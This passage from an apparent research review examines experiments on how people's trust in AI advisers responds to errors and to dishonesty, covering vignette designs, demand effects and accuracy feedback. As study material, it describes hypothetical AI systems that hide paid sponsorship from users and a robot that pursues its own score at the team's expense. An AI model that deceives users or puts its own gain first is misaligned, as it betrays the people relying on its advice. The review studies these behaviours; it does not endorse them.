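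A failure of information equivalence also doesn't always make the conclusion wrong. When Dafoe and colleagues ran a version of their experiment that kept background beliefs much more similar across conditions, readers were still less willing to attack the democracy, and the estimated effect was slightly larger.

### What the pilot study checked

In McGrath and colleagues' pilot, participants rated both performance and fairness after every story, so the data could show whether a story also changed the rating it wasn't meant to change. But they published only the comparison that matched each story's topic. We therefore don't know how the assistant with hidden sponsors scored on performance. If it scored about as well as the honest assistant, the integrity stories changed mostly what they were meant to change. If it scored, say, 30 points lower, the stories also changed how well participants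 thought the assistant performed.

With about 20 people per version, the pilot could have detected only a large spillover. Each person also rated three systems in a row and could compare them, whereas participants in the main studies read one story.

The pilot measured integrity with a single statement, "The system is fair". This covers only half of McGrath and colleagues' definition of integrity, which also includes serving the user's goals, and it doesn't mention honesty. People can judge a system's fairness and honesty differently. A car that openly announced a triple fare before the journey would be honest, but many passengers would call the fare unfair. A customer might also feel fairly treated by a site that dishonestly hid payments for its top place but still put the best plan there. The low fairness ratings therefore show that readers thought the systems had treated people badly,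 but not that they saw the systems as dishonest.

### Errors that lower perceived integrity

Spillover can also run from performance to integrity. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) give unusually clean evidence of this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, although they studied a human adviser's errors. They analysed answers from 157 Prolific participants, who each played a student planning a course schedule with an academic adviser. In some versions, the student picks an invalid course and the adviser fails to notice at first. The adviser then finds the problem in a rule book, asks an AI assistant to check the schedule, or receives an automatic warning from the AI. In the other versions, no error occurs. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, whether or not the adviser had made an error.

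Participants rated the adviser's expertise, integrity and benevolence on seven-point scales. For integrity, they rated how honest, sincere, just, unselfish and fair the adviser was. The error lowered integrity ratings (p = 0.004), even though the adviser did nothing dishonest in any version. Averaged over the three arrangements, integrity ratings fell by about 0.4 points, roughly half the 0.8-point drop in expertise ratings. Benevolence ratings also fell.

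Errors probably lower perceived integrity even when no AI is involved, but the evidence for this is firm only when the three arrangements are combined. When the adviser worked alone, perceived integrity averaged 5.52 with the error and 6.08 without it, the largest gap of the three. That group had only 48 people, and a calculation from the published averages puts its gap just short of statistical significance. But Kim and colleagues found no sign that the effect of errors depended on whether an AI was present or who called on it.

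People may be less inclined to judge the character of software than that of a human adviser, but the fact-checking experiment described earlier found a similar spillover for an automated system, which seemed less biased when it was more accurate. McGrath and colleagues' performance stories therefore need the same caution as their integrity stories. For example, a customer who spent six months on a plan with poor reception might suspect that someone had paid for it to be listed first.

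Kim and colleagues didn't test whether dishonesty lowers perceived competence when the outcome stays the same, which is the direction of influence that matters most for the integrity stories.

### No neutral story, extreme failures and overlapping questions

Every reader in McGrath and colleagues' studies learned something good or something bad about the system. Without a neutral group, we can't tell how much of each gap is trust lost through bad conduct rather than gained through good conduct. Average trust in the phone-plan assistant was 2.83 when it hid its sponsors and 5.09 when it didn't. If people who knew nothing about sponsorship would have given it 4.9, nearly the whole gap is lost trust, and a site has little to gain by advertising its honesty. If they would have given it 3.5, honesty is worth advertising. The scale's midpoint of 4 can't replace a neutral group because nobody knows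 whether people start there.

The contrasts between the stories are also extreme, which partly explains the very large values of d. Pilot participants rated the performance of the medical app that mistook dizziness for a broken leg at 12 out of 100. The results show that trust collapses when an adviser fails absurdly, but they are weak evidence of how much trust people would lose in an app whose diagnoses were right 85 per cent of the time instead of 95.

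Some statements on the Trust in Automation Scale also nearly repeat the story. If someone reads that an assistant concealed its sponsors and then agrees that "The system is deceptive", they have shown that they understood the text, but not necessarily that they distrust the assistant. The statements about underhanded behaviour and integrity have the same problem, as do those about reliability and dependability in the performance studies.

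Questions that overlap with the story may have inflated the full scale's results for integrity, but they can't have produced the effect by themselves. The three-item short form has no statement about honesty, yet it detected hidden sponsorship as well as the full scale did. Intention to follow the system's recommendation also fell sharply, and the statement measuring it doesn't repeat anything in the story. Overlap is harder to rule out for performance because the short form still includes the statement about reliability.

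In their first study, McGrath and colleagues predicted each reader's intention from demographic details, general readiness to trust, the story version and the trust score. They write that the trust score was the only significant predictor in the final model, but their table also marks the story version as significant for the car and the medical app, and general trust in people as significant for the car. For these two systems, then, intention still depended somewhat on the story version among readers with equal trust scores. The trust score was by far the strongest predictor for all three systems, so the main finding stands.

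The same table makes the story's separate effect hard to interpret. One column of coefficients for the car seems to be shifted down one row. Also, if the story versions were coded as stated, the coefficients would mean that good performance made people less willing to use the systems, but the averages show the opposite.

### Demand effects

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Vignette studies look vulnerable to this because someone who reads one short story about hidden sponsors and then answers 12 questions about trust can easily guess the hypothesis. Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025), in *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, warn that researchers in their field pay too little attention to the problem because they assume computerised procedures are immune.

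The most direct way to measure demand effects is to tell some participants the hypothesis and see whether the results change. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, did this with more than 12,000 people across five well-known experiments, including an earlier version of the one about attacking a democracy. About a third of the participants who weren't told the hypothesis picked it correctly from a list of six or seven. Telling people the hypothesis raised that share but didn't make the experiments' effects larger.

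Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants an extra 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the bonus increased the effect in the democracy experiment by 14 percentage points. It made no detectable difference in samples from a commercial survey company, where people were less attentive to the instructions. So some participants can produce the result that researchers want, but they don't seem to do so without a bonus. Mummolo and Peterson estimate that, on pessimistic assumptions, this behavior would inflate a typical effect of 18 percentage points to about 21.

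Later work mostly agrees. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) recruited from Prolific, as McGrath and colleagues did, and included a vignette about a moral dilemma. Hints about the hypothesis changed participants' beliefs about what the study was testing but not their answers. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) asked whether an unscrupulous researcher could manufacture a result by pushing the two groups in opposite directions. Even strong pressure didn't remove or reverse any real effect, but it sometimes created an apparent difference where none existed, so demand effects are a bigger worry for studies that report small effects.

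*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies and found a small average increase in answers that fit the hypothesis, of 0.21 standard deviations. In a new study, however, the effect would likely fall anywhere from a decrease of 0.46 to an increase of 0.89. Even an increase of 0.89 would explain only part of the smallest trust effect McGrath and colleagues found, which was 1.5, but it could easily explain the difference between one story's effect and another's.

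None of these experiments measured trust in AI. A participant could also give the expected answer without thinking about the researchers, because it seems obvious that a sensible person shouldn't trust a company that hides its sponsors. Revealing the hypothesis to some participants wouldn't detect this effect.

### A design that would separate integrity from performance

A better experiment could keep the comparison site and give every reader the same result. In all versions, the reader chose the top-ranked plan last time, and it was the cheapest one that met her needs. In the dishonest versions, she later learns that its provider had secretly paid for the top position. She has lost nothing, so any distrust must come from the secret payment or what she infers from it.

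Performance would then have to vary through the assistant's record with other customers. Each story could report an independent test in which the top plan suited either 95 or 70 customers out of 100. Crossing the two features gives four versions: accurate and honest, accurate and sponsored, inaccurate and honest, and inaccurate and sponsored. If T is the average trust in each version, the effect of honesty is the average of two comparisons:

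½ × [(T accurate, honest − T accurate, sponsored) + (T inaccurate, honest − T inaccurate, sponsored)]

The difference between the two comparisons would also show whether people forgive hidden payments more readily when the advice is good, but measuring it would take a much larger sample. Researchers would need about 350 readers per version, compared with McGrath and colleagues' 45, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

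A fifth group could supply the missing baseline by reading only the opening of the phone-plan story, in which the customer has used the site once before for a six-month plan.

Stating the test result in every version should stop readers from guessing how accurate a sponsored list is. Dafoe and colleagues found that such details help mainly with the beliefs they address and rarely remove the differences completely. Details can also make a story hard to believe. Some readers may doubt that a list sorted by secret payments would suit 95 customers in 100, so a pilot study would need to check that they believe the figure.

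Dafoe and colleagues had more success when chance decided the key fact within the story. In their most balanced version, an assassin's bullet either killed a president, leading to a military coup, or only wounded him, and the country stayed democratic. This gave readers less reason to think that the two countries had different histories. In a similar phone-plan story, the company's board could approve or reject a proposal to accept secret payments by a single vote. But integrity is partly a matter of character, and a company whose board came within one vote of deceiving its customers isn't a good example of honesty. This version would therefore work better as a check on the main experiment than as a replacement for it.

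All participants should rate the assistant's performance, fairness and honesty separately, and the researchers should publish all three ratings for every version. They could randomise the order of the questions, as Dafoe and colleagues did, to limit the influence of these ratings on the trust scores. They could also estimate demand effects by deliberately creating pressure to answer in a particular way, a method described in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017). Some participants would read that the researchers expect hidden payments to reduce trust, and others that they expect the opposite. The two groups' results would give plausible upper and lower limits for the effect without any such pressure.

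## Simulated advice with varying accuracy

In experiments with simulated advice, participants receive an adviser's recommendations over a series of tasks and have to notice its failures for themselves, unless someone points them out, whereas people who read a scenario learn about a failure in a sentence or two. Participants also make real decisions, often with money at stake, so researchers can compare what people say about an adviser with what they do.

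In the standard task, participants give a first answer, see the advice, and give a final answer. In some experiments, they then find out whether the advice was right. The researchers know the correct answers in advance and either write the advice themselves or select it from a real system's output. This lets them set the adviser's accuracy at any level and choose which items it gets wrong.

Many experiments leave out the first judgement or the feedback, which affects what their results mean. Without a first judgement, it is hard to tell reliance from coincidence, because people who ignore an adviser will still agree with it whenever both are right. Without feedback, people can recognise a bad adviser only if they know enough about the task to spot its mistakes or if someone tells them how accurate it is.

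### Stated and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach distinguished two ways of learning how good an adviser is. Stated accuracy is the share of correct predictions that a developer reports from a test on held-out data, which was not used to train the model. Observed accuracy is the share that users see the model get right in practice. The two often differ, for example when a model that did well on last year's customers does worse on this year's.

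Yin and colleagues ran large randomised experiments with laypeople. They measured trust by asking people about it and by counting how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. The model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could depend on observed accuracy. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) later added the model's confidence as a third performance indicator.

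Someone who weighs evidence sensibly would also rely less on a developer's claim as they gained experience with the assistant. Suppose a customer gives a claim of 90 per cent accuracy the same weight as 20 earlier recommendations, 18 of them right. If she then sees the assistant get six out of ten right, her new estimate is (18 + 6) ÷ (20 + 10), or 80 per cent. After 100 recommendations with the same success rate, it would be (18 + 60) ÷ (20 + 100), or 65 per cent, and the claim would have little effect.

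This calculation assumes that she can tell which recommendations were right, and in several later experiments participants could not.

### Hiding a poor adviser's accuracy

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, recruited 545 Americans through Prolific to read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television game show. On the show, three contestants claim to be the same person, and a panel questions them to find out who is telling the truth. Each participant read five transcripts and picked a contestant in each. They then saw an AI's picks and could keep their own answers or switch. Participants earned a $3 bonus if one of their final answers, chosen at random, was correct.

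GPT-4 made the AI's picks, but the researchers selected transcripts in which it had been right about one, two or three of the five. Random guessing succeeds a third of the time, so the least accurate adviser, at 20 per cent, did worse than chance. Some participants learned the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch, while the others learned only that an AI had made guesses. Nobody found out during the task whether a particular guess was right.

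| AI's accuracy | Switched to AI's answer: accuracy hidden | Switched to AI's answer: accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' own accuracy: hidden | Change in participants' own accuracy: disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy switched to the worst adviser's answers about as often as to the best adviser's. Their own answers were a poor guide to its accuracy, because they picked the right contestant only about 35 per cent of the time. They seem to have relied on a general expectation instead. In every group, participants thought on average that the AI had been right about three transcripts in five, which was true only of the best adviser. Bhattacharya and colleagues did not use a trust questionnaire, so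 this belief is their closest measure of trust.

Disclosure reduced switching to the worst adviser from 22 to 14 per cent of transcripts. Even 14 per cent is hard to justify. If the AI is right 20 per cent of the time, the two contestants it didn't pick share the remaining 80 per cent, so someone who has picked one of those two at random has a 40 per cent chance of being right. Switching halves that chance. Participants switched more often when they lacked confidence in their own answer or found the transcript difficult, so some may have followed the AI because they had no idea themselves.

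The evidence that disclosure changes reliance is stronger than the evidence that it improves decisions. Consulting the worst adviser lowered accuracy by five percentage points among people who didn't know how accurate it was, but didn't lower it among people who did. Yet the two groups' final answers were almost equally accurate, with 26 and 25 per cent correct. The uninformed group had started higher, at about 31 per cent compared with about 25 per cent for the informed group. That initial gap was within the range of chance and arose before anyone had heard of the AI.

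The rows of the table also aren't directly comparable, because each adviser was paired with its own set of transcripts, and the set that GPT-4 mostly got wrong was also harder for people.

### Choosing among systems of uncertain quality

Participants in Bhattacharya and colleagues' study had one adviser each, but people can often choose between several. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) used simulated AI systems to create what economists call a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones.

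The study's 330 Prolific participants each made 30 decisions: ten about whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. In each round they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad. Participants learned after every round whether the decision had been correct, but ten new systems then replaced the old ones, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it.

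Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was informative but incomplete. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had tested well despite being trained on poor data. If g is the share of good systems, the chance that a system with a high score is good is

g ÷ (g + (1 − g) ÷ 3)

When six in ten systems are bad, g is 0.4 and a high-scoring system has a two in three chance of being good. A participant who picks one can expect a correct answer about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a system picked at random and the 55 per cent that Erlei and colleagues expected of people working alone. When nine in ten are bad, the chance drops to one in four and the expected accuracy to about 34 per cent, so people should ignore the AI systems.

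Despite feedback over 30 rounds, people who saw only names didn't noticeably improve their estimates of how many systems were bad. Their estimates were too high when there were few bad systems and too low when there were many. Delegation fell as the number of bad systems rose, but not by enough. Across the groups that saw names alone or names with accuracy scores, people delegated about 60 per cent of decisions when three systems were bad, 48 per cent when six were, and 33 per cent when nine were.

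The accuracy scores had no detectable effect on how often people delegated, but they did affect which systems people chose and therefore how well people did. Out of every ten decisions, participants who saw the scores got about 1.2 more right when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were bad. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Another 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, and saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good one with certainty. They still delegated only 57.7 per cent of their decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct decisions out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have delegated too little because of overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust. They didn't measure trust with a questionnaire, so their data can't separate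 these explanations.

### Advice that gets worse midway

People who use the same adviser for a long time may notice when its quality changes. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, studied this with 131 people in four small experiments, two in a laboratory and two online. Some participants sorted abstract shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Everyone first did the task alone. In a second session, they saw the same images with advice that the researchers had made up and presented as coming from an AI.

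The second session had nine blocks of 24 images. The advice was right about 90 per cent of the time in the first three blocks, then 75, 60 and 45 per cent in the next three, and 90 per cent again in the last three. The researchers describe right-or-wrong feedback only for the practice rounds with shapes, so participants had to notice the decline by comparing the advice with their own impressions.

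Participants rated their trust and distrust five times. The first rating followed two blocks in which the advice was 90 per cent accurate. The second followed one block at 90 per cent and one at 75 per cent, and the third followed the two least accurate blocks. The last two ratings came after the advice had improved.

The paper contradicts itself about what happened to trust. Its abstract reports that trust increased and distrust decreased after the advice got worse, but its results, discussion and conclusion report the opposite. Both versions refer to the same change, between the first two ratings and the third, and no other change in trust between ratings was distinguishable from zero. So if reported trust rose at all, it rose while the advice was at its worst rather than when the advice improved again.

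The coefficients as published agree with the abstract. The comparison weights the third rating positively and the first two negatively, so its estimates of +0.17 for trust and −0.14 for distrust mean that trust rose and distrust fell. But Peters and Scharlau had predicted a fall in trust, and their discussion treats the result as one. A fall is also more plausible, and a reversed sign is an easy mistake to make. The study is therefore poor evidence that trust grows when an AI gets worse, but it isn't firm evidence of a fall either until someone resolves the contradiction. It is more certain when trust changed. A drop in accuracy from 90 to 75 per cent made no detectable difference, and trust changed only after accuracy fell further.

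The results on behaviour are clearer. Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, which shows how well someone tells two categories apart, regardless of any general preference for one answer:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

In the picture task, for instance, the hit rate could be the share of fake pictures that participants call fake, and the false-alarm rate the share of real pictures they call fake. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means guessing. For someone who favours neither answer, a d′ of 1 means about 69 per cent correct and a d′ of 2 about 84 per cent.

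Average d′ was 0.95 when people worked alone. With advice it was about 2.0 in the first three blocks, fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 while the advice was bad, and returned to 2.0 once the advice improved. Practice may explain part of the gain over working alone, since everyone did the session without advice first. The return to 2.0 suggests that the period of bad advice had no lasting effect on how people used the advice, though it may have affected their trust.

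Overall, people's final answers matched 86 per cent of the correct advice and 45 per cent of the wrong advice. Comparing these answers with those from the first session helps separate reliance from coincidence. Participants adopted the AI's answer 74 per cent of the time when it correctly contradicted their earlier answer, and 35 per cent of the time when it wrongly did so. These figures somewhat overstate the influence of the advice, because people who judge a difficult image twice on different days sometimes change their answer even without advice.

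Peters and Scharlau also told about half of the participants to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to use the AI, but this didn't improve performance. Those who got this warning resisted wrong advice at most slightly better than the others and gained a little less from correct advice. The warning may have had little effect because a general warning doesn't help people work out which answers are wrong.

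### Violated expectations

An error can affect trust only if people notice it. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues propose that people notice errors when they compare an output with what they expected and find a mismatch. They tested the idea online with 218 German speakers, who each rated how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk.

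Participants read each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. For three applicants, the score matched an assessment by graduate students specialising in organisational psychology. For the other three, it was 40 per cent too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how much the applicant's grades, English skills and other qualifications raised or lowered the score.

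Average trust was 2.97 out of 5 for accurate scores and 2.53 for inaccurate ones. Participants' own ratings differed from the accurate scores by an average of 15 points and from the inaccurate ones by 27. After each applicant, participants also said whether the algorithm's score was what they expected. In a statistical model, their answers accounted for the entire effect of accuracy on trust, but for only 5.3 points of its 12.3-point effect on the distance between participants' ratings and the scores.

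Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen, explains the remaining 7 points. But anchoring should pull people towards a low score, and these 7 points are extra distance from it. A simpler explanation is that someone who read only the CV and ignored the algorithm would end up close to an accurate score and far from an inaccurate one, whether or not the score surprised them. The distances show that people didn't simply copy bad scores. But because participants gave no rating before they saw the score, the distances don't show how much weight they gave to good ones.

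The expectations account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Participants reported their surprise and their trust at the same point, so the analysis can't show which came first. They may also have taken "a value that I expected" to mean little more than "a value I agree with". If so, an accurate adviser would lose trust in the same way whenever it contradicted a user who was wrong. Hunsicker and colleagues accept that an AI can violate expectations by being right, but they didn't test that case.

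The bar charts were meant to help people catch errors, but people who saw them stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't. The charts for inaccurate scores contained the same bias as the scores themselves, so an applicant with fluent English could have a bar showing that English had counted against them. Anyone who checked the chart against the CV could have noticed the problem. The charts made participants feel that they understood the algorithm better, which may have been enough to persuade them. The charts had no detectable effect on trust ratings, so a researcher who had measured only trust would have missed the harm.

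### The timing and severity of one error

People can also form different impressions of two equally accurate advisers, depending on which errors the advisers make and when. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people from Prolific a sequence of 14 images with an AI's classifications. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children from harmful content.

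The AI made one mistake, except in a control group, where it made none. The mistake was always to flag something harmless as dangerous, and it came on the first image, the last, or a random one in between. It was either severe or minor, according to ratings the researchers had collected from 117 other people.

A severe mistake on the last image left average trust at 2.72 out of 5, the lowest score for any combination of timing and severity. A minor mistake in the same position left it at 3.35. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." People whose AI failed on the last image rated it while the error was still fresh. Those whose AI failed on the first image saw 13 correct classifications before rating it, and some of the moderators said this had changed their minds.

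The evidence that late, severe errors have a special effect is suggestive. When Freel and colleagues excluded participants who had seen no error, the effects of severity and timing were each still significant, but their interaction was not (p = 0.08).

Because the differences between individual groups were significant only in the military version, they also conclude that people forgive late, severe errors less readily when the stakes are high. But a severe final error lowered trust in both versions, by 0.85 points in the military one and 0.55 points in the social media one, compared with no error. With 16 groups of about 23 people, one of these differences could easily reach significance and the other miss it by chance. Analyzing all the groups together showed no significant effect of the setting. The study also measured only trust, so we don't know whether a severe final error would have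 stopped people from following the AI's next classification.

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, likewise found in one experiment that a single visible error substantially reduced trust. That experiment, the larger of two, gave 294 people financial advice over three rounds. In the other, which compared human and algorithmic advisers, the 189 participants initially favoured the algorithm. In Han and Ko's account, signs of accuracy build trust at first, and explanations after an error help repair it.

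Whether such a repair is desirable depends on the adviser. If a financial system has corrected an isolated mistake, an explanation can stop customers from abandoning good advice. If the system is likely to repeat the mistake, the same explanation could lead them to lose more money. Hunsicker and colleagues' bar charts show that an explanation can increase reliance on a wrong output.

### Clinicians and 21 successive cases

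Clinicians should be better able than most participants to judge advice on its merits. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study with 59 nurses and nine physicians from an online panel. Each participant read 21 short invented cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. For each case, they accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated it, and then learned whether it was correct. They gained ten points for a good decision and lost ten for a bad one.

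The AI was right in ten of the 21 cases. Participants accepted 84 per cent of the correct recommendations and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. They made the right choice about two-thirds of the time, compared with the 52 per cent they would have achieved by rejecting every recommendation. Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted a missing answer as a rejection. Excluding missing answers, participants accepted 87 per cent of the correct recommendations and 52 per cent of the wrong ones.

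The trust score was the average of three ratings from 1 to 7, of trust in the recommendation, its transparency, and the participant's likelihood of acting on it. Wrong recommendations scored about 0.8 points lower than correct ones, after adjustment for other differences. The first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.38 for the fourth to 3.56 for the fifth. Participants gave these ratings before they received feedback, so many of them must have found the fifth recommendation suspicious without being told it was wrong. Even so, 28 of the 68 participants accepted it.

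Repeated feedback didn't lead people to abandon the AI. They had seen it fail many times by the seventeenth case, yet 53 of the 68 accepted its correct recommendation in that case. Trust declined over the 21 cases in one set but not in the other. Choudhury and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap in trust between correct and wrong recommendations grew with practice. Each case was about a different patient, so a nurse who learned that the AI had misdiagnosed one patient would know that it was fallible, but not whether it was right about the next.

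Knowledge may have done more to help people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. In an exploratory analysis, the gap in trust between correct and wrong recommendations was 0.7 points larger among people with more than ten years' experience, and 0.3 points smaller for cases participants found difficult. Choudhury and colleagues treat these results as hypotheses to test, which is sensible because the study had 68 participants and no preregistered analysis.

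The study has other limits. The researchers assigned the wrong recommendations to particular cases, so features of those cases may explain some of the differences. Nobody verified that participants were clinicians. Most were nurses, who may have less practice at making diagnoses than the physicians the task seems to suit. Participants made no diagnosis of their own before seeing the AI's, so some may have accepted it because they would have reached the same diagnosis themselves.

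### When performance changes reliance

These experiments differ in how participants could find out that advice was bad, which explains much of the difference in their results.

| Study | Sample | How people could judge the advice | Trust or belief | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 545 online | Disclosed accuracy in some groups, no feedback | With accuracy hidden, expected about 60% accuracy from every adviser | Switched to the 20% adviser in 22% of transcripts when accuracy was hidden, 14% when disclosed |
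| Erlei and colleagues | 330 online | Feedback every round, accuracy scores in some groups | Estimates of the number of bad systems barely improved | Scores changed which system people chose, but not how often they delegated |
| Peters and Scharlau | 131, laboratory and online | Their own view of each image | Changed after the worst advice, direction unclear | Final answers matched 86% of correct and 45% of wrong advice |
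| Hunsicker and colleagues | 218 online | The applicants' CVs | 2.97 out of 5 for accurate scores, 2.53 for inaccurate | Ratings 15 points from accurate scores, 27 from inaccurate |
| Freel and colleagues | 364 online | Their own view of each image | Lowest (2.72 out of 5) after a severe final error | Not measured |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 68 clinicians online | Professional knowledge, feedback after every case | About 0.8 points out of 7 lower for wrong advice | Accepted 84% of correct and 50% of wrong advice |

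An adviser's performance changes what people do only if they can see its errors, learn its accuracy from someone else, or know enough to judge its advice. The lie-detection experiment gives the clearest evidence, because participants in the hidden groups had almost none of these advantages and followed good and bad advisers alike. A single sentence about accuracy made participants more selective. The people who judged images, CVs and medical cases knew something about the task, and they distinguished good advice from bad without being told its accuracy.

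Seeing an adviser's errors seems to help only when people can use them in their next decision. Erlei and colleagues' participants received feedback 30 times, but always about a system they would not use again. The clinicians kept the same AI, but its mistakes followed no pattern they could use. None of these experiments tested an adviser that always failed on the same kind of case, such as customers who travel abroad. Feedback would probably be more useful then, because people could learn when to ignore the advice.

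Information about accuracy does not guarantee good decisions either. Some people followed an adviser that they knew was worse than guessing, and others refused to delegate to a system that they could see was excellent. People also misjudge their own ability. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' groups with the best adviser, participants' average confidence in their own answers was about 60 out of 100, but only about 37 per cent of those answers were right. To decide whether to follow an adviser that is right 50 per cent of the time, people need to know how often they would be right without it.

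McGrath and colleagues avoided all of these difficulties by describing the failures in their scenarios, so every reader learned exactly what had gone wrong. A real customer on a comparison site may have none of that information. Her bill shows what she pays, but not what a better plan would have cost. The site may not publish how often its top plan suits people. If she could judge the plans herself, she would have less reason to ask for a recommendation.

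## Experiments on visible dishonesty and inconsistency

The advisers in the accuracy experiments made mistakes but gave people little reason to suspect their motives. Other researchers have used games that make the motive visible. The system either makes a mistake or acts in its own interest, and the participant loses the same amount either way, so any difference in trust should come from the reason for the loss. In the scenario studies, by contrast, dishonesty usually came with a larger loss. The drawback is that most of the games involve a robot teammate or opponent, which is quite different from an assistant that recommends phone plans.

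### Why one dishonest act might cost more than one mistake

In the 1980s, psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston, who studied how people judge each other, argued for an asymmetry: one bad act is strong evidence of bad character, while one failure is weak evidence of low ability. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) gives the example of a mathematician who solves a complex problem and then gets a simple sum wrong. People don't think much less of her, because a poor mathematician couldn't have solved the problem. But they remember a student for the one exam in which he cheated, and his honest exams don't help him much, because cheats take many exams honestly too.

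The argument amounts to a claim about probabilities:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a bad adviser does this ÷ chance that a good adviser does this)

Suppose a customer thinks there is a one in five chance that a comparison site is dishonest and a one in five chance that its matching is poor. Dishonest sites hide a sponsor in 30 per cent of their lists, and honest ones do so by oversight in 1 per cent. If she discovers one hidden sponsor, the odds that the site is dishonest rise from 1:4 to 30:4, a probability of about 88 per cent. Poor matching produces a bad recommendation 40 per cent of the time, and good matching does so 10 per cent of the time. One bad recommendation therefore raises the odds of poor matching from 1:4 to 4:4, or 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but the asymmetry requires only that good systems make mistakes fairly often and honest ones hardly ever deceive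 anyone.

That assumption is less reliable for software than for people. A human adviser who makes a mistake may have been tired, but a program may well repeat its mistake when the same case comes up again. People who expect machines to be nearly perfect will also find a single error more revealing.

There is also evidence for the opposite expectation. *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), a book comparing Americans' reactions to scenarios about human and machine actions, concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes the evidence as more than 80 randomised experiments. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* presents a model in which condemnation of a machine rises almost only with the harm it does, while condemnation of a person rises with harm multiplied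 by perceived intention. This is why, in the model, people are harder on machines than on humans after an accident.

If people take this attitude toward an AI adviser, a greedy system and a clumsy one should lose the same amount of trust when they do the same damage. But people may care more about motives when deciding whether to rely on a system again than when judging an action in a story.

### Losing the same amount to a blunder or to greed

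Robotics researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell designed a search game to test this directly. They first published the design without results, in *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2022). In the game, a player and a robot search a grid for hidden objects over ten rounds. They share a team score, and each also has an individual score.

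| What the robot collects | Team score | Robot's own score | What its behaviour suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 | It works properly |
| Red circle | −100 | 0 | It is bad at the task |
| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 | It puts itself first |

The team loses the same amount from the red circle as from the pink triangle. The only difference is that the robot gains from the triangle, which gives it an apparent motive.

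Players can't watch the robot search. At the end of each round, they choose whether to add its score to the team's or discard it, and only then find out what it collected, so they have to base the choice on its record in earlier rounds. After the tenth round, players complete a questionnaire called the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which covers both performance and morals.

The choices and the questionnaire need separate interpretations. A player who cares only about the team score has as much reason to discard red circles as to discard pink triangles. If players discard the selfish robot's score more often, they must either expect greed to recur more reliably than clumsiness or dislike cooperating with a cheat. In either case, motive would affect reliance. A low moral rating for the selfish robot on the questionnaire is less informative, because calling the robot unethical nearly repeats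 the description of what it did.

Trivedi and colleagues reported that the moral violation had a significant effect on trust in preliminary results from the online game, which had about 100 players. This result doesn't show that the moral violation had a larger effect than the performance violation. The group's later paper, *Do Humans Trust Robots that Violate Moral Trust?* (2024), reports that a moral violation damaged trust more than a performance violation of the same size and with the same consequences. This supports the asymmetry and counts against the idea that people judge machines by outcomes alone. But the paper's main conclusion is about trust in general, and how far it extends to reliance has to be judged from the integrate-or-discard choices, not the questionnaire.

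Trivedi and colleagues also planned an in-person version with about 100 new participants, set in a realistic three-dimensional office. Players of the online game had to memorise what each shape was worth, so the new version replaced the gold star with a fire extinguisher, the red circle with a fire, and the pink triangle with a "life potion". These objects are easier to remember, but they may bring back the problem that the original game solved. Because a fire looks dangerous and a life potion sounds helpful, the two failures may no longer seem equally bad, even though they would still match in points.

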